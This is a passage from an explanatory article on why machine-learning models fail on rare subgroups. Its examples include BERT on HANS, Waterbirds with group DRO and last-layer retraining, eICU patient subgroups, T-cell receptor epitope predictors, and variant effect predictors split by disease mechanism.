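DA still got only 26% on the pairs that break the overlap rule. Because it ignores word order, it cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", and more examples won't change that. The other three networks could represent the difference but hadn't learned to use it when trained on MNLI alone.

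The new training pairs came from the same templates as the test, so the networks might have memorised the templates. To check, the team withheld six templates at a time from the added data and tested on those. Some results were very good. For example, BERT's score on pairs that swap subject and object rose from 0% to 100%, even though it hadn't trained on that template.

BERT did badly on passive sentences. In one template, the passive premise implies the hypothesis ("The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors"), and in another it does not. When the team withheld either template and trained on the other, BERT scored 0% on the withheld one, apparently because it had learned to give the same answer to every passive premise. The added examples had removed one shortcut but created another because they were also unbalanced.

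The added pairs also helped on a test by other researchers that uses sentences comparing two things. BERT's accuracy on pairs that break the overlap rule rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

So a lack of contradicting examples was a large part of the problem. As the team points out, the experiment does not show how many would have been enough, because it went from a few hundred natural exceptions straight to thousands of artificial ones.

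### The same training, a hundred times

When examples are scarce, the result can also depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. On 9,815 MNLI pairs not used in training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs agreed on 93% of the pairs on average.

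On the HANS pairs that break the overlap rule, the runs scored from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On pairs with swapped subjects and objects, they scored from 0% to 66%. Exceptions to the rule are so rare in MNLI that handling them well or badly barely changes a run's benchmark score, so a developer following the usual procedure would have no reason to pick the better run.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 networks. The networks fall into two sets, matching the split between good and bad scores on the overlap pairs. Researchers can gradually change one network's weights into those of another in the same set without passing through high error, but not into those of a network in the other set. This suggests that the two sets had learned different solutions,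 and that training a bad run a bit longer would not have made it a good one.

The 12% for BERT in the original HANS table came from a single network. Comparing two training methods on a rare group requires several runs of each, even if the aggregate scores barely vary.

### Waterbirds

The other experiment used photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind had the matching background.

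| Group | Training images | Share | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

(The four sizes are from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, who list them in reverse order.)

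In the test set, half the birds of each kind were on each background, which gave the team enough images to measure accuracy on the small groups. To compute the average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training set, so the average reflects how the network would do on the original mix.

A ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached an average accuracy of 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the mix, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

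That network had gone through the training images 300 times. After a single pass, the average accuracy was already 93.8%, but the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, far below chance. The worst group was almost certainly the waterbirds on land. If so, the errors depended on the background and not just on a general tendency to answer "landbird", because given the group shares, the average could reach 93.8% only if the network got at least 77% of the waterbirds on water right.

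### Why average loss tolerates the failure

Standard training adjusts a network to minimise its average loss, where the loss is a measure of how wrong each answer is. If group g makes up a share p_g of the training data and has a mean loss of L_g, then

average loss = sum over groups of p_g × L_g

A group with a 1.2% share contributes only 1.2% of its loss. To see when this favours a shortcut, count plain mistakes as the loss and compare two simple classifiers. One uses only the background, and is wrong on every exception and right on everything else. The other uses only the bird, and is wrong at the same rate e in every group. If the exceptions make up a share p of the data, the background classifier has an error rate of p and the bird classifier has an error rate of e. The shortcut has the lower average whenever

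p < e

In Waterbirds, p is 240 out of 4,795, or 5%. The mistakes on the training images would be roughly:

| Classifier | Typical images (4,555) | Exceptions (240) | All images | Accuracy on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0 | 240 | 240 | 0% |
| Bird only, 90% accurate | 456 | 24 | 480 | 90% |
| Bird only, 97% accurate | 137 | 7 | 144 | 97% |

Until the network can recognise birds with more than 95% accuracy, it does better on average by using the background. The same applies to chest drains or any other clue that is easy to see and nearly always right.

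A real network can combine the two clues, but it is still less accurate on the exceptions. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. To minimise mistakes on this mix, a network should answer "landbird" for any bird on land unless the bird's appearance favours "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1. On water, the odds against a landbird are only about 6 to 1, which helps explain why accuracy is lowest for waterbirds on land.

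Relying on the background is not a mistake if future images have the same mix. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a class of regression models that using such a feature can lower the loss on new data that resembles the training data. Relying on the background is harmful when the mix changes or when the rare group is the one that matters.

### Memorising the exceptions

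The formula explains the network better after one pass through the training data than after 300. After 300 passes, training accuracy was 100% in every group, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The average no longer hid a large training loss in any group, but the network still misclassified 40% of new waterbirds on land. It had memorised the exceptions in its training data using details that don't carry over to other images.

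*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies why large networks end up this way. A network big enough to fit every training image can do so in many ways. It can recognise birds and memorise the few it finds hard, or it can go by the background and memorise the 240 exceptions. According to the paper, training tends towards solutions that need less memorising. If the network would find 480 birds hard, going by the background means memorising only half as many images. This is the same comparison of p with e, but it counts images to memorise instead of mistakes.

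Their experiments fit this account. They trained networks of increasing size to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, and gave the rare groups extra weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group on new images. Large networks made no mistakes on the training images and had better average accuracy, but they misclassified more than 60% of the worst group on new images.

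In artificial data, where the team could set everything, larger models did worse on the rare groups only when both the typical cases outnumbered the exceptions by enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the true feature. Rarity alone, then, does not produce the failure. When all the groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group too.

### Giving the rare groups more weight

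If the problem is that rare groups have too little weight in training, giving them more should help, even without new images. Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. Upweighting draws training examples from each of the four groups equally often. The exceptions then make up 50% of the examples drawn instead of 5%, so a classifier that used only the background would be wrong half the time. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss.

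| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

All three rows used the same training images, so those images must have contained enough information for the network to do much better on the worst group. The average fell because the network stopped using a clue that works 95% of the time.

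These results depended on stopping early or penalising large weights, both of which limit memorisation. Without them, group DRO reached 76.9% on the worst group in Waterbirds and made no difference on CelebA (41.1% with or without it). Once a network has memorised a group, its loss on that group is almost zero, so multiplying that loss by a larger factor changes little.

Discarding images also works surprisingly well. Kirichenko and colleagues quote a published worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for ordinary training on a random subset of Waterbirds with groups of equal size. Since the smallest of the four groups has 56 images, such a subset has at most 224 of the 4,795 images. This network could therefore do well with 56 examples of waterbirds on land, which were too few only relative to the thousands of images that supported the shortcut.

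Upweighting is not a reliable fix, however. On MNLI, with the pairs split by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word such as "never", worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with standard training and 64.8% with upweighting. Group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

### Does the network lack the feature or ignore it?

A network that fails on waterbirds on land may never have learned to recognise a waterbird, or it may recognise one and let the background outweigh it. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background:

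| Training images with the matching background | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. It scored below chance on normal images, but with the background removed it recognised birds about as well as the other networks. It had learned to recognise the birds, but on normal images its predictions mostly followed the background instead.

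This led to a repair that takes little compute, which the team called deep feature reweighting and others call last-layer retraining. Most of an image network turns the picture into a list of numbers, or features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them to reach an answer. The team kept the features of a normally trained network and replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small set of images, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. A new last layer can only reweight the features the network already computes, so those features must have contained the information about the bird.

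It may not have come from Waterbirds, though, because the network had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs that includes many birds. The team therefore trained other networks from scratch on pairs of small images stacked one above the other. The top image was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom image was harder to classify. When the shortcut was right for every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature when the bottom image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training images contradicted the shortcut, recovery worked for cars and trucks as well.

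So a network can fail to learn the feature if it is hard to learn and the shortcut never fails in training. A few training examples where the shortcut fails may be enough for the network to learn the feature, but too few to make the network rely on it.

### Later work on the same test

More recent studies have tested how much of the repair comes from balance. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, followed up on reports that retraining the last layer helps even when the retraining images are as unbalanced as the original ones. They varied the ratio of exceptions to typical images from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training and the retraining, keeping the total number of images fixed. Retraining gave a clear gain only when its images were better balanced than the original ones. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two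 fixed datasets, because the benefit rises and falls with the balance. However, equal groups were not the best mix for MNLI.

Weighting exceptions more heavily does not work if the training set contains none. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% with the full Waterbirds training set, but 27.6% when every bird on the wrong background is removed from it.

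Good features matter as well. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied group DRO to only the last layer, using features from a deliberately simple training procedure, and got 65.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds. The published figure for group DRO on a whole network is 91.4%. The two tests differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a new last layer may not always be enough.

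The four groups can also hide smaller ones. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the rare group changed. PDE, a method that had done very well on the original test, dropped by about 35%. A high score on waterbirds on land may therefore depend on which waterbirds are in the test. Some Waterbirds labels are also wrong, as Hill and colleagues note, so small differences between methods mean little.

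### When more data helps: intensive-care patients

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether a failing group simply needs more data, as both experiments might suggest. They used records from 12 American hospitals in eICU, a database of intensive-care patients, where nobody had planted a shortcut. They trained models to predict a yes-or-no outcome, starting each with 1,000 patients from one hospital. They then added 1,000 patients from either the same hospital or another one, and measured the change in accuracy for Black patients, white patients and a third group labelled "other".

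The effect of adding data depended on the hospital and the patient group. At one hospital, adding patients from any source raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always lowered it for the "other" group. Even extra patients from the same hospital sometimes made a group's results worse. Across hospitals, the best choice of added data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points on average, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst choice lowered it by 4.1.

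The obvious ways of choosing data did not work. Increases in a group's share of the training set were not significantly related to changes in the group's accuracy. Adding more patients from the group did not reliably produce larger gains, and neither did choosing patients who resembled those in the test hospital.

A group's accuracy did tend to rise when added data reduced its mean discrepancy, the paper's term for the gap between how often the model predicts the outcome in that group and how often the outcome happens. If 12% of a group die and the model predicts death for 4%, the discrepancy is 8 percentage points, and at least 8% of the predictions must be wrong.

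That relationship is partly arithmetic. The error rate is the number of missed cases plus false alarms, divided by the number of patients. The discrepancy is the difference between those two counts, divided by the same number of patients, so it almost equals the error rate when nearly all the mistakes are missed cases. The discrepancy also has limited use for choosing data in advance, because calculating it requires a model already trained on the added patients and a test group with known outcomes, which are enough to measure the accuracy directly.

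Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities after training to match observed rates. They conclude that choosing data well and then calibrating works best and also improves the worst outcomes. Their table supports the claim about worst outcomes only for white patients. For the "other" group, the worst choice of data lowered accuracy by 3.4 points without calibration and by 13.0 points with it.

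Some of the variation is probably noise. At the hospital where the "other" group did worse, that group was 5% of patients, or about 20 in a test set of 400, so one patient changes the group's accuracy by about five points. The team averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

In the HANS experiment, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen knew which rule the networks were following, and half of the sentence pairs they added to the training data contradicted it. But a patient's ethnicity doesn't show what a model is getting wrong, so another thousand records from patients of that ethnicity may contain few of the cases that would correct the error.

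## Immune receptor models, split by whether the target was in the training data

In immunology, researchers can look up how many training examples a model had for each target and group its results by that number. T cells, which find infected or cancerous cells, each carry a receptor made of two protein chains, alpha and beta. The receptor binds to certain short protein fragments, called epitopes, that other cells display on their surface. An epitope is typically a string of about nine amino acids. The models predict whether a receptor binds an epitope from the sequences of both. A model that could do this for any epitope would help in designing cancer vaccines, because tumour mutations create epitopes that no laboratory has tested.

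Known binding pairs concentrate on a few epitopes. In *Enhancing TCR specificity predictions by combined pan- and peptide-specific training*, Jensen and Nielsen (2024) collected pairs for 435 epitopes but kept only 26, because the others had too few distinct receptors. Four of those 26 epitopes accounted for 58% of the 6,353 remaining pairs.

The public databases hold almost no receptor-epitope pairs known not to bind, so researchers make their own negatives. They usually shuffle the known pairs, matching each receptor with an epitope other than the one it is known to bind. Most of these pairs don't bind, but some do, since one receptor can recognise several epitopes.

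### Seen and unseen epitopes

Weber, Born and Rodriguez Martínez (2021), in *TITAN*, trained several versions of a neural network and compared them with an earlier network, ImRex. They also built a simple baseline that finds the most similar training pairs and goes with the majority. All the models trained on the same data, and the test pairs came from a different database. None of the test receptors had appeared in training. The epitopes had appeared in 9,740 of the test pairs ("seen") and not in the other 1,458 ("unseen"). Some of the AUROCs were:

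| Model | Seen epitopes | Unseen epitopes |
|---|---|---|
| ImRex | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| TITAN, basic | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| TITAN, pretrained | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| TITAN, pretrained, epitope part frozen, augmented | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The pretrained versions were first trained on about 424,000 pairs of proteins and small molecules. The last version then kept the part that processes epitopes fixed, and trained on several ways of writing each epitope's chemical structure. Of the eight TITAN versions, it scored best on seen epitopes and worst on unseen ones, so a developer who tested only on seen epitopes would have picked the worst version for new targets.

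The 0.78 is probably a fluke. Weber and colleagues also ran ten-fold cross-validation on a larger dataset. When no epitope appeared in more than one fold, the same pretrained version averaged 0.56, and no version did better than 0.62. When folds could share epitopes, the best version reached 0.87. *TSpred* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later reported that TITAN's code used the test score to decide how long to train, which tends to inflate results.

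Weber and colleagues warn that a test set of about 1,500 pairs can produce outliers. The number of different epitopes probably matters more than the number of pairs, because a model tends to get pairs that share an epitope right or wrong together. Each part of the cross-validation had about 4,600 pairs. If those pairs were independent, chance would move the AUROC by only about 0.01, but the TITAN versions' scores had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06 between parts. The baseline's 0.37 may also come from a few epitopes that happened to score badly, since the baseline averaged 0.54 in the cross-validation.

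### Epitopes as name tags

TITAN assigns each amino acid an attention weight, which controls how much it contributes to the prediction. In the basic version, the weights on the receptor varied from one receptor to the next, but the weights on the epitope fell on the same few positions for every epitope. The amino acids at those positions were still enough to tell 185 of the 192 epitopes apart.

Weber and colleagues concluded that the network was using these amino acids to identify the epitope and apply memorized features of its receptors, without learning why they bind. The training history fits this explanation. On unseen epitopes, the basic version did best in its first 10 to 20 passes through the data, before the fixed pattern had formed, while on seen epitopes it kept improving. Identifying the epitope works for every epitope in training, unlike relying on the background in the Waterbirds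 photographs, which was wrong for 5% of the training images. Lowering the average loss therefore does little to make the network learn anything more general.

Changing an epitope slightly is a good way to test whether a model has learned more than the epitope's identity. In *Benchmarking of T cell receptor-epitope predictors with ePytope-TCR*, Drost, Chernysheva and colleagues (2025) tested 18 published models against laboratory measurements of how T cells respond when one amino acid in an epitope changes. The best model averaged an AUROC of 0.61. For one receptor that recognises a well-studied epitope from cytomegalovirus, that model scored every mutant above 0.95, including those the receptor no longer responded to.

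Drost and colleagues also tested three models that treat each epitope as a category and do not take its sequence as input. On the epitopes they covered, these models often did as well as or better than the models that use the sequence. We would expect this if the sequence-based models use the sequence mainly to identify the epitope.

### How many examples does an epitope need?

In their main benchmark, Drost and colleagues ran 21 published models on 638 receptors and 14 viral epitopes. They grouped the epitopes by how many matching beta-chain sequences the public databases held:

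| Known sequences for the epitope | AUROC of the best model |
|---|---|
| 500 or more | 0.85 |
| 4 to 499 | 0.57 |
| 3 or fewer | 0.59 |

Across the 14 epitopes, the average AUROC of the five best models correlated at 0.69 with the logarithm of the number of known sequences. Scores were low for two epitopes despite their 94 and 223 known beta chains. The databases had the matching alpha chain for only six receptors of the first epitope and none of the second. Four of the five best models use both chains, so these epitopes were almost unseen for them. The number of training examples is a good stratifying variable only if it counts examples the model can use.

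Four epitopes accounted for 76% of the receptors in the benchmark, so a score weighted by frequency would mostly reflect those four. For 14 of the 21 models, the AUROC for all pairs pooled together was lower than the average of the AUROCs calculated separately for each of the 14 epitopes. Models tended to give familiar epitopes higher scores whether or not the receptor bound, which ranked many non-binding pairs for familiar epitopes above binding pairs for rare ones. Differences between groups therefore lowered the pooled score, whereas they raised it in the two-ward example.

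Well-studied epitopes may differ from others in more ways than their number of examples. Most of the well-predicted epitopes in the benchmark, for instance, were ones that cells display on the same common molecule, HLA-A\*02:01. Garcia Noceda, Noakes and colleagues (2026), in *ImmSET*, varied the training data directly. They trained a network on between 20 and 500 epitopes, with between 20 and 180 receptors for each, and tested it on epitopes at least four edits away from any in training. An edit means changing, adding or removing one amino acid. With P epitopes and T receptors per epitope, the best fit was

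AUROC ∝ P^0.078 × T^0.036

According to this formula, doubling the number of epitopes raises the AUROC by about 5.6%, for example from 0.60 to 0.63, while doubling the receptors per epitope raises it by about 2.5%. Collecting more receptors for the same few epitopes is cheaper but helps less with new epitopes. Progress from more data alone could be slow. *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* (Quast, Raybould and Deane, 2026) cites an estimate that sequence-based models would need at least 1,000 times as much data to generalise to unseen epitopes.

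To test their model, NetTCR-2.2, on epitopes with no training examples, Jensen and Nielsen trained it 26 times, leaving out a different epitope each time and testing on it. The AUROC was slightly above chance for most epitopes. They also used a stricter measure, AUC 0.1, because a useful model must produce very few false alarms. One person has about 100 million different receptors, so wrongly flagging 10% of them would produce about ten million false alarms.

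The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, the share of negatives that a model wrongly labels positive, as the threshold changes. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, and AUC 0.1 is the area up to a false positive rate of 10%. Researchers usually rescale AUC 0.1 so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On that scale, a score of 0.60 means the model finds 24% of the binders on average over this part of the curve, compared with 5% for random guessing.

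By this measure, NetTCR-2.2 performed close to chance on every left-out epitope except FEDLRLLSF and FEDLRVLSF (each letter stands for one amino acid). These two influenza epitopes differ by a single amino acid, so when one was left out, the training data still contained a near copy of it.

A few training examples can make a large difference. Jensen and Nielsen gave their models between five and 100 known receptors for each of eight epitopes. Five were enough to beat chance, and with more than 15 their best combination of models had an AUROC close to 0.8. These results are probably optimistic for other epitopes, because Jensen and Nielsen chose eight on which the full model already did well.

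When Kim and colleagues limited each of the same 26 epitopes to at most 100 receptors, the AUROC of their model, TSpred, fell from 0.857 to 0.553, although every epitope was still in the training data. The loss of training data is one explanation, and shuffled negatives may be another. In the full dataset, most of the negatives for a rare epitope are receptors that bind one of the common epitopes, so a model can reject them by recognising which epitope they bind. This method works less well when the number of receptors per epitope is limited.

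Having many examples doesn't guarantee a good score either. NetTCR-2.2 did poorly on KLGGALQAK and AVFDRKSDAK, which had 902 and 716 known receptors. All of those receptors came from one sequencing technique, and Jensen and Nielsen suspect that many of the labels are wrong. As with the chest X-rays, bad labels can make a group look harder than it is. When Jensen and Nielsen removed suspicious pairs from the training data, average performance on the full test data improved.

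### The IMMREP contests

A series of public contests called IMMREP has tested many of these models on new data. The 2022 contest covered 17 seen epitopes, and the best average AUROC was 0.85. Jensen and Nielsen later found that about a quarter of the binding pairs in the test data were nearly identical to training pairs. Across models and epitopes, AUROC correlated at 0.43 with the share of near-duplicates and at only 0.06 with the number of training examples. Drost and colleagues found a much stronger relationship with the amount of data, but all 17 epitopes in the contest had at least 36 training examples, so it did not test how models perform on epitopes with none.

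The 2023 contest included both seen and unseen epitopes and drew 398 submissions from 53 teams. Most methods were close to random on the unseen epitopes, according to *Lessons learned from the IMMREP23 TCR-epitope prediction challenge*. The organisers also introduced a bias when they constructed the negative test pairs. Several teams noticed it, which made the results harder to interpret.

The 2025 contest used only unseen epitopes. IEDB (2025), the public epitope database that helped run it, announced a blinded test on 20 epitopes from common viruses. *IMMREP25* reports 126 submissions, and the best methods had an AUC 0.1 of 0.60 when averaged over epitopes. The average gives each epitope equal weight, so a few easy epitopes with many receptors could not dominate it. The best methods did significantly better than random, but scores on seen epitopes in the earlier contests were typically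 0.7 or more.

The top methods in 2025 used predicted three-dimensional structures, which might capture how binding works better than sequences do. Garcia Noceda and colleagues have since shown that methods using only sequences can be competitive when there is enough data. Their network beat methods based on the structure predictor AlphaFold on the test epitopes displayed by HLA-A\*02:01. The AlphaFold methods were clearly better on epitopes displayed by HLA-B\*40:01, a molecule missing from the network's training data. The comparison is not fully independent, since the team works for Adaptive Biotechnologies, which supplied both the contest's test data and the network's private training data.

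### Can a model really score 0.86 on unseen epitopes?

A review, *Computational identification of B- and T-cell epitopes*, puts reported AUROCs for this task between about 0.6 and 0.98, with the high end only on epitopes seen in training. However, in *epiTCR-KDA*, Pham, Su and colleagues (2024) report high AUROCs on unseen epitopes too. Their model, which uses the angles between neighbouring amino acids in predicted structures, had an AUROC of 0.86 on epitopes that none of the compared models had trained on, while the next best model had 0.62. In a second test, they retrained three competitors on the same data. Their model scored 0.91 on unseen epitopes, while two of the competitors, epiTCR and NetTCR, scored 0.58 and 0.59.

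The non-binding pairs are one reason to be cautious. In the data that Pham and colleagues first collected, 1,637 of the 1,681 epitopes appeared only in binding pairs. To balance this, they paired 2,506 fragments of normal human proteins with receptors and labelled all of these pairs as non-binding. A model could therefore be right for most epitopes and fragments by learning to tell the normal human fragments from the epitopes, without using the receptor.

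An epitope with only binding pairs or only non-binding pairs has no AUROC of its own. It can affect the pooled AUROC only through comparisons with pairs from other epitopes, and those comparisons don't show whether the model can pick out the right receptors for a target.

There is some evidence against this explanation. After retraining, epiTCR and NetTCR could have used the same shortcut, but they did badly on unseen epitopes. Pham and colleagues also report 0.92 on a set of 447,398 pairs from just seven unseen epitopes. That score could still be misleading if binding is much more common for some of the seven than for others, because the model could raise its score by telling the epitopes apart. Scoring each epitope separately would show whether this happened, and so would testing a version of the model without the receptor as input.

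Other ways of choosing negatives can let a model infer the label from the receptor alone. Some researchers take receptors from healthy donors and assume these receptors don't bind the epitope. The binding receptors come from different experiments, so the two sets can differ in ways unrelated to binding. Vandoren, Van Deuren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Learning for TCR Repertoire Epitope Annotation and Pattern Discovery* that a model can score well by learning those differences.

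Kim and colleagues tested TSpred on unseen epitopes and got an AUROC of 0.651 with receptors from healthy donors as negatives and 0.550 with shuffled pairs. The two datasets also had different epitopes, 26 in the first and 753 in the second, so the negatives may not explain the whole difference. A competing model, TEINet, did very well with the healthy donors' receptors and poorly in the tests that used only shuffled pairs. It had already trained on 100,000 receptor sequences, which may have helped it recognise where a receptor came from.

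Shuffling has to happen separately within the training and test data. In the 2022 contest, some receptors from the test set's binding pairs also appeared in the training set as shuffled negatives. Models trained on all the epitopes together could learn that these receptors never bind, which lowered their test scores.

Similarity between epitopes can also inflate scores. Garcia Noceda and colleagues trained a network with only receptors as input. It still scored above chance on unseen epitopes one edit away from a training epitope, because similar epitopes often bind similar receptors. At four edits, the advantage disappeared. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they split their 753 epitopes by distance from the training data. TSpred scored 0.550 overall, but averaged 0.692 on the nearest test epitopes and 0.449 on the farthest.

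Pham and colleagues counted an epitope as unseen if its sequence differed at all from those in the training data, so some unseen epitopes may have been a single edit away from a training epitope. They found that the model's predictions agreed more closely with the labels of training pairs that had similar angles, which suggests that near neighbours helped. Repeating the test on epitopes at least four edits from the training data, with shuffled negatives and a separate score for each epitope, would show how much of the 0.86 remains.

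## Predictors of harmful mutations, split by how the mutation causes disease

The receptor models do badly on new epitopes largely because they have no training examples of them. Programs that predict which mutations cause disease also do worse on some groups of mutations, and labelled examples of those groups are scarce too. But programs that never trained on disease labels have the same weakness, so the shortage of labelled examples can't be the whole cause.

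These programs mostly deal with missense mutations, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another. In sickle-cell disease, a single replacement makes haemoglobin molecules join into long chains after releasing their oxygen. A different replacement at the same position causes a milder disease, as *Enhancing missense variant classification in predicted intrinsically disordered regions* (2026) explains. Everyone carries rare missense mutations, most of them harmless, and doctors often can't tell which ones matter. In *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree*, Livesey and Marsh (2026) report that 57% of the protein-altering and other single-letter DNA changes that ClinVar, a public database, could match to a standard protein were of uncertain significance in December 2024.

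Variant effect predictors score how harmful each mutation is likely to be. Most rely heavily on conservation, which is how little an amino acid varies between related proteins in different species. Replacing an amino acid that rarely varies is probably harmful. Many predictors also use the protein's three-dimensional structure.

### Three ways a mutation can cause disease

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A loss-of-function mutation stops a protein from working normally. For example, one mutation in the gene PAX6 prevents its protein from binding DNA and causes aniridia, in which the iris is missing. One working copy of PAX6 is not enough, a situation called haploinsufficiency. In recessive diseases, people become ill only if both copies fail.

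A gain-of-function mutation makes a protein too active or gives it a new activity. For example, the protein BRAF passes on growth signals, and cells control it partly by attaching phosphate groups. A well-known cancer mutation in BRAF mimics an attached phosphate and switches the signal on.

With a dominant-negative mutation, the faulty protein interferes with the normal protein made from the other gene copy. Disorders of keratin, which forms strengthening filaments in skin, are a classic example. If a protein works in clusters of four that assemble at random, and half of its molecules are faulty, only (1/2)⁴, or one in 16, of the clusters will contain no faulty molecules. Losing one gene copy altogether would leave about half the normal number of clusters. A dominant-negative mutation can therefore be worse than having no protein from that copy, provided the faulty protein is intact enough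 to join the cluster.

The mechanism affects which treatments are suitable. Badonyi and Marsh (2025), in *Prevalence of loss-of-function, gain-of-function and dominant-negative mechanisms...*, point out that gene therapy can often make up for a loss of function by supplying a working copy of the gene. Gain-of-function and dominant-negative mutations usually call for a drug that blocks the faulty protein, or for editing or silencing its gene.

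### Testing predictors by mechanism

In *Loss-of-function, gain-of-function and dominant-negative mutations...*, Gerasimavicius, Livesey and Marsh (2022) tested how well predictors detect each kind of mutation. They used 13,050 mutations that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, from 1,261 genes whose proteins have a known structure. For comparison, they took 211,266 missense variants from gnomAD, a database of DNA from more than 140,000 people, and treated these as benign.

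The team assigned each gene a mechanism and applied it to all of that gene's harmful mutations. They counted recessive genes as loss of function. For dominant genes, where one faulty copy is enough to cause disease, they used an expert list of haploinsufficient genes, then searched a catalogue of genetic diseases for terms such as "dominant negative" and read the matching entries.

They began with FoldX, a program that estimates how much a mutation changes the stability of a protein's folded shape. The size of the change served as the score. Its AUROC was 0.677 over all the mutations, but 0.10 to 0.15 higher for loss of function than for the other two mechanisms. The average predicted changes show why:

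| Mechanism | Mean change in stability (kcal/mol) | Share predicted to make the protein more stable |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function, recessive | 4.02 | 10% |
| Loss of function, haploinsufficient | 4.18 | 12% |
| Dominant-negative | 2.66 | 17% |
| Gain of function | 2.42 | 21% |

(The mean changes are for each protein on its own, and the percentages take its binding partners into account.)

A mutation that makes a protein unfold usually destroys its function. But an overactive protein generally has to keep its shape to be active, and a dominant-negative one has to keep enough of its shape to bind to the normal protein. FoldX therefore tends to rate harmful mutations of these two kinds as mild. On average, their scores were closer to those of benign variants than to those of loss-of-function mutations.

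Researchers often treat a change of more than 1.5 kcal/mol as damaging. That was close to the best threshold for haploinsufficient genes (1.59), but the best one for gain-of-function genes was 1.16, so the usual threshold would miss many harmful mutations in those genes.

Gerasimavicius and colleagues then tested 45 variant effect predictors, and nearly all of them did worse on gain-of-function and dominant-negative mutations. The researchers had expected the predictors based on conservation to do about equally well on all three mechanisms, since these programs do not use protein structure.

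### Too few examples, or too weak a signal?

Under-coverage could explain the gap for predictors trained on known disease mutations, if most of those mutations cause loss of function, but it can't for FoldX, which calculates stability and uses no disease labels.

The simplest of the 45 predictors were substitution matrices, fixed tables that score how different two amino acids are. They give a swap the same score wherever it occurs. These tables also did worse on gain-of-function and dominant-negative mutations than on mutations in haploinsufficient genes, so the swaps were milder. DeepSequence, which learns only from related protein sequences and uses no such table, also did worse on these mutations. Gerasimavicius and colleagues concluded that gain-of-function and dominant-negative mutations also fall at less conserved positions, although they could run DeepSequence on only 168 proteins.

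Badonyi and Marsh (2024), in *Proteome-scale prediction of molecular mechanisms underlying dominant genetic diseases*, found the same pattern with newer predictors. They compared two that were trained on labelled mutations, MetaRNN and VARITY_R, with two that were not, ESM-1v and EVE. All four did better on genes classed as loss of function. Another model predicted these classes, and one of its inputs used ESM-1v scores, so the test was not fully independent for ESM-1v.

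A predictor that uses no disease labels can't have too few of them for one group. Its gap must come from a weaker signal, meaning that the evidence it uses separates harmful from harmless mutations less well in that group. A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless mutations follow bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

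AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d is 1 for loss of function and 0.5 for gain of function, the AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.64. That gap of 0.12 is similar to the one for FoldX, and no number of labelled examples would close it for a predictor that had only this score to go on. In the sentence-pair experiment, by contrast, extra examples helped because the word order that settled the answer was already in the input.

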